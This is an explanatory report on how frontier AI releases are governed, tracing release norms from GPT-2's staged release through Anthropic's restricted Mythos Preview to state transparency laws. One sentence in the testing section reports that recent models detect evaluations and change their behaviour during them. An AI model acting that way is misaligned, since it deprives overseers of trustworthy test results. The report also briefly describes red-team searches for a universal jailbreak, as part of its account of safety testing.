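# Industry self-regulation and government regulation of frontier AI releases

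## What is a release norm, and who sets the rules for frontier models today?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models and largely decide for themselves when a new one is ready for the public. A release norm is a shared expectation about how developers should test, restrict, document and release a new model, whether or not any law requires it. A company's private routine becomes a norm once rivals, customers and officials expect developers to follow it and want an explanation when one doesn't.

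"At or near the highest level" is too loose for a statute, so lawmakers use stand-ins. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared nine sets of rules in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found that US bills often count the computing operations used in training and add a threshold for cost or revenue. The idea of a computing threshold came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which set it at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 and also lets officials designate smaller models that they consider dangerous. A US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* in the Federal Register, uses tested ability instead of computing power. Under that order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which systems count as "covered frontier models" based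 on classified tests of hacking skill. Developers can estimate a model's computing total before training begins, but the total is a rough guide to danger. Testing measures danger more directly, but it can't be done until there is a model to test, and developers cannot read a classified threshold in advance.

### The decisions in a release

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts that Anthropic gave the model only to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers, so that they could repair their systems first. This is restricted access, which means releasing a model only to vetted users, such as organisations that defend critical software. A developer can also choose staged release, which means making a model available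 in steps, to more users or in stronger versions, with time between the steps to watch for harm. Under either approach, the timing of a release is linked to who receives it, because delaying public access can give defenders a head start. Restricted access also depends on keeping other people out, and unauthorised users got into Mythos within weeks, according to reports that Just Security cites.

A developer can offer a model as a hosted service or publish its weights. A hosted model runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, quickly add a filter or close an account. Publishing the weights, the numbers that training produced, lets anyone download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies if a danger is discovered later. The US government has faced this limit with Chinese models. The Center for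 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It assessed GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, only after Z.ai had published the weights, according to the list of CAISI's work published by NIST, the standards institute that houses the unit.

Pre-release testing checks a model for dangerous capabilities before it becomes available. The developer may do it alone or involve a government or an independent body. Lawmakers have not settled whether to require outside testers. CSIS found that Illinois does, while legislators elsewhere wrote the requirement into bills and later removed it. The results of any test also warrant caution. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it, and that full access to weights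 and training logs does not solve the problem.

The test results should inform the safeguards. Some safeguards shape the model's answers, such as training it to refuse certain requests or filtering its inputs and outputs. Others protect the weights from theft, which could make a hosted model open without the developer intending it. Documentation comes last. Developers commonly publish a "system card", a report of what they tested, what they found and how they responded, and outsiders rely heavily on it to judge whether the earlier decisions were sound.

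### From habit to licence

Rules about these decisions range from one company's routine to a legal bar on releasing without permission. The table orders them by legal force.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Who checks it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's habit | Nobody; it grows out of past releases | Nobody | At most, comment in the press |
| Published safety framework | The company | The company, plus outsiders who compare its text with its conduct | Loss of reputation; possibly a case for deceiving consumers |
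| Joint commitment | Several companies, often at a government's invitation | Usually nobody with a right to inspect | Criticism from the other signatories and the host |
| Industry standard | A standards body in which companies take part | Auditors and customers | Lost contracts or certificates; a weaker position in court |
| Supervised self-regulation | An industry body, whose rules an agency can overrule | The body's own inspectors, with the agency above them | Fines, or exclusion from the trade |
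| Transparency law | A legislature sets the duty; the company writes most of the content | A regulator or attorney general | Penalties for silence or false statements; the model can stay on sale |
| Licence | A legislature or agency | An agency, before release | The release itself is unlawful |

A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply; Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. It is a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that the law does not require. Such promises still have legal weight. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) explains that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive claims about AI without any AI statute. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a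 law firm's advice to clients, urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that the commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators. This advice is sensible for clients but a problem for anyone hoping to build norms from promises, because a company that fears being held to its word may promise less.

Joint commitments add peer pressure and publicity. Twenty AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, which CSIS counts among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compared. On 29 September 2026, the White House unveiled an accord with AI companies, and the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). President Trump has called the accord "morally binding"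 (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The phrase describes the sanction accurately, since a signatory that withdraws faces moral and reputational consequences.

BBB National Programs notes that courts and regulators often treat a voluntary standard as a reference point for reasonable conduct, so a company that ignored one may have to explain itself after an accident. Its example is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary but widely cited. Supervised self-regulation goes further, because members cannot ignore the industry body. The usual model is FINRA, which regulates US securities brokers under a federal agency's supervision. BBB National Programs, which runs self-regulation schemes and so has a stake in the question, observes that the June executive order does nothing to encourage independent self-regulation in AI. It also distinguishes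 review, in which a company shows its model to officials for a few weeks, from accountability, which requires a standard to measure the model against and someone who can act on a failure.

The two legal forms at the bottom of the table, transparency laws and licences, give regulators different powers over a model that is dangerous but honestly described. A regulator can do very little about such a model under a transparency law such as California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but a licensing agency can refuse to license it. Some arrangements fit more than one row. The EU Code of Practice, for example, is voluntary, but companies sign it to show that they comply with a binding act. A standard without legal force may still change a developer's behaviour more than a disclosure law with small fines if every large customer insists on it.

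### Expertise and externality

Supporters of self-regulation argue that developers are the first to learn what their models can do and can rewrite a release policy in weeks. By contrast, the European Union's duties for the most advanced models became enforceable only a full year after they took effect. CSIS interprets the industry's preference for light frameworks as a wish to keep decisions close to each company's own products and business, and cautions against reading it as a wish to do less about safety. The James Madison Institute, a think tank in Florida, argues that a government that controls a laboratory's access to revenue can extract concessions, and that concessions that at first serve the public can end up restricting speech.

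The opposing argument is about externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Suppose a release would earn the developer a gain *g* and cause expected harm *H*, and that the developer would bear only a share *s* of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. A developer that weighs only its own gains and losses will release whenever *g* > *sH*. If *s* is one twentieth, it will accept expected harms of up to twenty times its gain. A hospital whose records a criminal locks with the model's help has no say in the decision. Just Security argues that Anthropic's choice about Mythos looked reasonable, but that no regulator could have demanded it and the next company may choose differently. Rost makes the same complaint in terms of political theory, asking whether the people affected by a decision have any practical means to challenge, review or override it.

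A developer's private calculation can also make it too cautious. Much of a model's benefit goes to outsiders too, and a company that cannot charge for all of it, or that fears blame, may hold back something the public would be better off having. The externality argument therefore shows that the developer's calculation leaves out effects on other people, but not that every release comes too early. The argument is strongest for catastrophic harm, where damages could exceed anything a company can pay and *s* shrinks accordingly.

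If a government can acquire the developers' knowledge without building the models itself, the expertise argument is much weaker, though the advantage of speed remains. CAISI's testing agreements with five companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) are the main American attempt to find out whether this is possible.

### Who can stop a release in December 2026

The US Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to seek permission before releasing a model. The June executive order invites companies to give the government early access but expressly states that it does not authorise a mandatory licence. CAISI works through voluntary agreements, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which uses the center's new official name, lists no power over releases among its tasks. California can already require disclosure,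 and New York will be able to once its RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, but Just Security notes that neither state's law lets regulators halt a deployment.

The Commerce Department nevertheless took two models off the market in June. Its letter of 12 June, described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew them from all users, and the department ended the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. The legal basis for the controls is uncertain. A second essay in Just Security identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the likely authority, while an essay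 on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether giving someone access to a model counts as an export. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told a House committee the letter had needed no review by other agencies. In practice, then, one department can interrupt a release, at least until a court rules otherwise.

Government pressure can have a similar effect to an order. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, at the administration's urging, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that the government had vetted; Stratfor reports that the company objected to this as a long-term default. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that outsiders still could not tell which models it covers. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt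 lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) had earlier reported that the exemption was intended for cheaper models of a kind that developers cannot recall. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only, and the GPT-5.6 episode gives some support to this critic's judgment.

The European Union has the clearest written power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to a model, require a provider to reduce risks, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The provider can instead offer commitments,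 which the Commission can make binding, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Officials say they will try technical discussions with the company first. A developer must notify the Commission that it is building one of the most advanced models, but it does not need a licence or have to wait for approval.

The British government's AI Security Institute examines frontier models, and Rost classes it as a system of pre-deployment evaluation. The government set it up to do research and testing, without a regulator's power to forbid a release. It is unclear whether ministers could use an older law to restrict a model, as the US government did with export controls.

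According to the James Madison Institute, China's registration process for AI products turned into licensing, and the state now has a veto over which products its citizens can use. The institute opposes pre-approval in the United States and cites China as a warning, so its summary is no substitute for the Chinese rules themselves. The summary also concerns products for people inside China, so it is unclear whether a Chinese developer needs anyone's approval to publish weights for the rest of the world to download.

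## When one company holds a model back, do others follow?

OpenAI withheld its language model GPT-2 in February 2019, and Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. No law required either decision, and both companies presented their decisions as lessons for the rest of the industry. Other developers then acted in similar ways. It is harder to establish whether they were following, because companies that face the same danger, have the same large customers and share the same fear of blame can adopt the same policy independently.

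### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a much smaller version of its language model GPT-2 and withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) attributes the decision to concern that people would use such models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale, for instance in misleading news articles, impersonation and spam.

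The company called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the model. It claimed only that withholding the weights would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss what to publish.

The idea of releasing the model in steps came afterwards. MIT Technology Review describes it as a revision that OpenAI made in May, three months after the initial refusal. That month the company published a version with 355 million parameters, and in August one with 774 million, while selected partners studied the unpublished sizes. The full model followed on 5 November, the date of The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355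 and 774 million, so accounts of the episode differ.)

In choosing the May version, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of it, how much demand there was for beneficial uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. Because of the last factor, a developer's decision to hold a model back depends partly on how quickly others are progressing. OpenAI justified the May release partly by saying that many others could already train a system of that ability.

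OpenAI used evidence gathered between GPT-2's releases to help decide on the next one, as the staged release was designed to allow. In August it reported that 72% of one group of readers in a Cornell University study had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. Cornell also scored credibility by model size, giving 6.07 out of 10 to the version released in May, 6.72 to August's and 6.91 to the full model. OpenAI cited the small size of the last increase as a reason to release the full model in November.

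Other results were less reassuring. The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI had estimated in August that a usable detector would need at least 99.9% accuracy, but its own detector caught only about 95% of the full model's text. The company released the model anyway, having seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Most people had not had access to the full model until then, so the lack of evidence could mean that withholding it had prevented misuse or that the risk had been small from the start.

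The capability did not stay secret for long. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says that two graduate students at Brown University replicated the model that month, though neither had a background in language modelling.

Several groups that could have published a large model chose not to. Hugging Face, which builds open-source language software, declined to release the large GPT-2. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar system that wrote fake news so researchers could study how to detect it. AI21 Labs, an AI start-up, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator and explained that this was equivalent in size to the public versions of Grover and GPT-2. AI21's explanation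 is the best evidence in this episode that a norm had begun to form, because the company measured its release against what others had released and evidently thought outsiders would want to know how it compared.

Staged release was a short-lived norm at best. By November 2019 other developers had published models larger than GPT-2, so OpenAI's delay could do little to keep the capability from anyone. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

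### From delay to controlled access

OpenAI did not repeat the experiment with GPT-3. From June 2020 it offered its new models through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI later wrote that misuse through the API often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. This is an argument for hosting models, but also against withholding them for long, because a developer that guesses wrongly about the harms may spend extra months of private study preparing for the wrong ones.

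In June 2022, OpenAI, AI21 Labs and Cohere jointly published *Best practices for deploying language models* (OpenAI, 2022). It recommends that providers publish usage rules that prohibit material harm and enforce them through measures such as rate limits, content filters and approval of applications. It also recommends that they evaluate their models, document known weaknesses, disclose what they learn about misuse and make sure workers who review outputs are treated well. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provided statements of support.

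The principles that AI21 and two other companies signed in 2022 include no waiting period, no level of ability at which a developer should hold a model back, and no way to check who complies. AI21 had limited the size of its public model in 2019, but the 2022 document covered how to run a service that was already on sale. The companies offered the principles for open-source releases too, but rate limits and approval of applications require a hosted model. The agreement was close to what the three companies were already doing as sellers of API access, which made it easy to sign and probably easy to keep.

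Developers who planned to share their models' weights had a different problem, which was controlling who got them and when. Stability AI first released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 as a hosted version, planning to publish the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that somebody leaked them 12 days after the launch. Meta tried to restrict access to LLaMA, a family of language models of up to 65 billion parameters, which it announced on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would grant access case by case, under a noncommercial licence, to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. It wanted to let people without large computing resources study such models and to prevent misuse.

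The second aim failed after a week, when someone posted a download link for the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. Every approved researcher had received a complete copy, so any one of them could defeat the restriction by sharing it. The unauthorised users who got into Mythos Preview three years later could only use a hosted model, which is a smaller failure than losing the weights.

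### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The evidence of danger was more concrete than for GPT-2. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports thousands of severe flaws unknown to the software's makers, and describes three that the maintainers had since fixed. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In the third case, the model combined several flaws in the core of Linux to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account.

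Willison (2026), an independent software developer, checked part of this in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He traced the OpenBSD repair through the project's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. He also quotes Anthropic's report that its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks.

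Britain's AI Security Institute published an outside measurement in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set of exercises, the model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73% of the expert-level exercises; before April 2025, no model could complete any of them. The institute also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system. Even with that limit, Anthropic had a stronger case for caution in 2026 than OpenAI had in 2019, when OpenAI was mostly imagining what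 people might do with fluent text.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven outside launch partners under the name Project Glasswing. They were three cloud providers (Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services), two security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), four hardware makers (Nvidia, Cisco, Apple and Broadcom), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

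Anthropic and its partners were soon finding flaws faster than people could fix them. According to the 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had found more than ten thousand severe flaws in about six weeks. In a separate scan of open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 severe flaws, of which the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. The number patched was low partly because the usual convention allows 90 days before anyone discloses a flaw publicly. Even so, the value of a head start depends on how fast people can repair software, and giving more organisations a better tool for finding flaws does not by itself speed up repairs.

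On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was still not available to the public because general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

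One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It also released Claude Mythos 5, but only to vetted users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they detect one, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user is told. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

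Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as though it had no safeguards. They found none, though the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic said the safeguards were robust enough for general release.

That judgment seems to conflict with the statement of 2 June. They are compatible if the decisive tests finished in the week between them, or if the earlier text was out of date when it appeared. Outsiders cannot tell, because no external standard defined how much robustness was enough. Fable 5 also launched only 63 days after Mythos Preview was announced, less than the 90 days that the disclosure convention allows for a single flaw. Anthropic was relying much more on the classifiers than on defenders having finished their repairs.

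A government order took both models off the market three days after the launch. Anthropic has since restored them and kept the two-version arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model that is still limited to vetted organisations and is the same underneath as the public Fable 5.2. The table compares the lengths of the restrictions.

| Model | Restricted from | Open to the public from | Gap | What ended the restriction |
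|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 38 weeks | OpenAI completed its stages |
| Stable Diffusion, weights | 2022 | 12 days after the hosted launch | Under 2 weeks | A leak |
| LLaMA, weights | 24 February 2023 | 3 March 2023 | 1 week | A leak |
| Mythos-class model with full safeguards | 7 April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 9 weeks | Anthropic judged its new safeguards sufficient |
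| Mythos-class model with safeguards lifted | 7 April 2026 | Still restricted in December 2026 | 34 weeks so far | Nothing yet |

### Did OpenAI follow Anthropic?

OpenAI appears to have copied Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview. A week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with fewer restrictions on security work, only to vetted defenders. Willison (2026) called it "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos" in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*.

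The dates do not support the idea that OpenAI followed Anthropic in restricting access. OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February, two months before anyone outside a small circle could use Anthropic's Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a pilot in which users who verify their identity face less friction in security work, with an invitation-only tier for teams that need more permissive models. OpenAI launched the pilot in response to GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called its safeguards precautionary and had no definitive evidence that the model could fully automate an attack. OpenAI also seems to have planned a restricted model before Anthropic's announcement. On the day of that announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos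 model due to hacking risks* cited a source who said that OpenAI was already finalising a similar model for release through Trusted Access.

If any company borrowed from another, it may have been Anthropic. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes monitors that rerouted risky requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and Fable 5 used the same method four months later. There is no evidence of copying in this direction either. The method is a natural solution for any company that has a weaker model, and it annoys customers less than a refusal.

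Anthropic and OpenAI differed on whether to delay the main model, the choice that matters most for a norm of restraint. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) records that API access followed a day later. The two models may not have been equally capable, but the AI Security Institute found that both substantially exceeded its previous trend for the length of hacking task that AI could complete. Anthropic's head of security testing had told Axios that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to release similarly capable models. The institute's evidence indicates that the lead may have been only weeks.

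OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with safeguards it described as its strongest to date (OpenAI, 2026). Nine days earlier, in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), it had said that existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release of current models, and that it expected versions of them to suffice for the more powerful models coming next. In its view, only models trained to be more permissive needed restricted access. Anthropic reached much the same position in June. By then, both companies were selling a filtered model to everyone and a less restricted one to users they had vetted.

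So the companies' practices have converged. But a norm, as defined earlier, also requires that people expect the practice and want an explanation when a company departs from it. Describing cyber safeguards at launch may meet that test, since OpenAI and Anthropic both now do so at length. Delaying a release does not meet it, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public while Anthropic was still holding back. OpenAI justified the decision by its own safeguards and did not treat Anthropic's caution as a standard it had to answer to. The later restriction of GPT-5.6 is weak evidence of a voluntary norm, because the administration had urged it.

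Two companies are weak evidence about a whole industry. Google joined Glasswing as a launch partner and offered participants access to Mythos Preview through its cloud service, which shows that it is willing to use and sell a rival's restricted model, but not that it would restrict its own. Nor does the conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI show what xAI, Meta or the leading Chinese developers would do. The Chinese developers matter most, because after a single open-weight release of a model with comparable ability, no one could ever again vet who gets the capability. Z.ai has already released GLM-5.2 with open weights, though the release alone does not show whether the model could do what Mythos Preview could. Anthropic warned in June that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse.

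### Safety, capacity, publicity and sales

A company can have several reasons for holding a model back, and they often lead to the same action. Limited computing capacity is the easiest to separate from the others, because Anthropic was open about it when it launched Fable 5. Subscribers could use the model at no extra cost until 22 June, after which they would have to buy credits until the company had enough capacity to restore it to their plans. This was a form of staged release, but it had nothing to do with watching for harm, because customers who paid by usage could have done just as much damage and had full access from the first day.

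The case of Mythos Preview is less clear. Anthropic gave only safety reasons for restricting it. It charged $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million of output (a token is a word or part of one), and two months later charged less than half as much for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The high price may mean that the model was expensive to run and that Anthropic could not have served it to millions of people, but it may equally mean that Anthropic could charge more because customers had no alternative.

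Companies that hold models back have faced accusations of seeking publicity since 2019. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, also from DeepLearning.AI, argues that Anthropic's approach came from OpenAI's early playbook and had "elements of a publicity stunt", though it allows that the caution might be justified. It adds that a company loses little by creating a stir while it prepares to sell a model, as long as the model outperforms its competitors. Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but he still thought the restriction was warranted. He relied on people with no stake in Anthropic's marketing. Maintainers of Linux and of curl, a program that a vast range of software uses to transfer data, had described a sudden change from worthless AI-written bug reports to many good ones. His approach seems right, because a publicity motive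 is a reason to look for evidence that the company does not control.

Sales motives are harder to separate from safety motives. Anthropic chose its June recipients partly by the damage that an attack on their code could do, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Organisations of that size are also customers that AI companies want. The $100 million in credits paid for defensive work, but also let large companies build their routines around a product they would later pay for. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* concludes that selective access gives both firms "the best of both worlds", since they can keep dangerous abilities away from criminals while charging for them as they consider going public. Fable 5's classifiers look for dangerous requests and also for attempts to train a competing model on Fable's answers.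 Anthropic presents the search for copying as a safety measure because the copy might lack safeguards, but it also protects the company's lead.

A practice adopted from mixed motives can still be worthwhile, and those motives may help it last. OpenAI gave away every version of GPT-2 that it published, so a rival that copied its delay would have gained little except goodwill. A rival that copies the two-version arrangement gets a premium product, which is probably part of why the arrangement has spread and the delay did not. The arrangement seems likely to break down at companies that have no premium security business or that give their weights away, because they have much less reason to adopt it.

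### Who gets to defend themselves?

A company that restricts access to the best tool for finding software flaws decides whose systems become safer first, which invites a complaint that a general release does not. According to Axios, organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview, and security vendors urgently sought access because a competitor that had it might build products they could not match. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI objected on principle, writing that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed clear criteria and identity checks, to be automated over time, and said it was expanding its programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams.

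Anthropic could fairly reply that a company that must start somewhere does the most good by starting with widely used code, because the repairs reach people who never had access to the model. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and anyone who updates the browser benefits. Releasing the model to everyone at once would also have been a private company's decision, with the risk falling on people who had no say in it.

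The reply applies better to shared software than to everything else. A regional hospital that runs its own patched-together systems benefits only partly from a safer browser, and it would have struggled to show that an attack on its code could affect 100 million people. Anthropic conceded the problem of scale in June, when about 200 organisations had the most advanced tools and it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers would probably need them.

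Under OpenAI's alternative, a private company still decides who gets access. OpenAI writes the criteria, and it first released GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Handpicking users excludes many legitimate defenders, while an identity check admits more of them but also lets in anyone with genuine identification who intends harm. This is presumably why OpenAI asks for more than identity in the higher tiers.

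A third approach would take the choice away from the developer. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access to a new model, because auditors might keep quiet about unflattering results if the developer could cut off their access. The same worry applies to a security firm whose business depends on early access to the next model like Mythos. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and government might be the ideal home for work like Glasswing "in the medium term". In October, it opened its Cyber Verification Program to applications for three tiers of access and moved the existing Glasswing members into one of them. This is closer to OpenAI's method than to the original list of partners, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

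## How can a voluntary practice become law?

Companies still decide who may use a restricted model, but publishing a safety framework, once voluntary, has become a legal duty. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and two years later California passed a law that requires the largest developers to publish and follow one. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union included many of the same elements in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

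### From Anthropic's policy to three state laws

Anthropic (2023) announced its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into "AI safety levels", loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Under the policy, if tests showed that a model had certain dangerous abilities, Anthropic would not deploy it or train a more powerful one until specified safeguards were in place. The company placed its models of the time at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were no more useful to a weapon-maker than a search engine. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show some ability to act on its own. Anthropic promised not to deploy such a model if expert attackers could still get any meaningful help from it in causing a catastrophe. It left level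 4 undefined but promised to write the rules for that level before it reached level 3.

Anthropic said it hoped the policy would give "useful inspiration to policymakers". Six weeks later, in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, its chief executive told the governments gathered in Britain that such policies were not a substitute for regulation "but rather a prototype for it" (Amodei, 2023). He hoped that companies would improve on the idea and that governments would turn the best elements into "testing and auditing regimes with accountability and oversight", rather than write Anthropic's own text into statute.

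Governments had a part in this from the start. Anthropic borrowed its levels from an official standard, and it noted that its level 2 measures overlapped with commitments it had just made to the White House. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledges that the British government was already urging developers to adopt such policies. The idea came from ARC Evals, a non-profit now called METR that tests models. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Both companies may have been responding to the same officials and advocates as Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) credits its own policy with encouraging the two frameworks, which fits the dates but is hard to prove.

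On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies agreed at first, and four joined later. The signatories included Meta, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explain how its safeguards would keep risks below them. If no safeguard could do so, it would not develop or deploy the model "at all". Nobody had a right to inspect the signatories, but companies on three continents had now promised to follow a policy that three American-owned laboratories had already adopted.

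The EU had meanwhile adopted its AI Act, which obliges developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", secure their models and report serious incidents. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out these general duties in detail. A developer that doesn't sign it has to show compliance with the Act in some other way. The Code's chapter on safety and security begins with a framework much like the ones companies had been publishing.

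California's first attempt, SB 1047, went further than any company's practice. According to a California State Assembly analysis, it would have required shutdown capabilities, outside audits and a new state agency, and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned a report from outside experts, which emphasised transparency. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, then wrote a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025.

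California's legislature cited company practice as a reason for SB 53. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) includes a finding that the major developers had already voluntarily made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The legislature concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardised.

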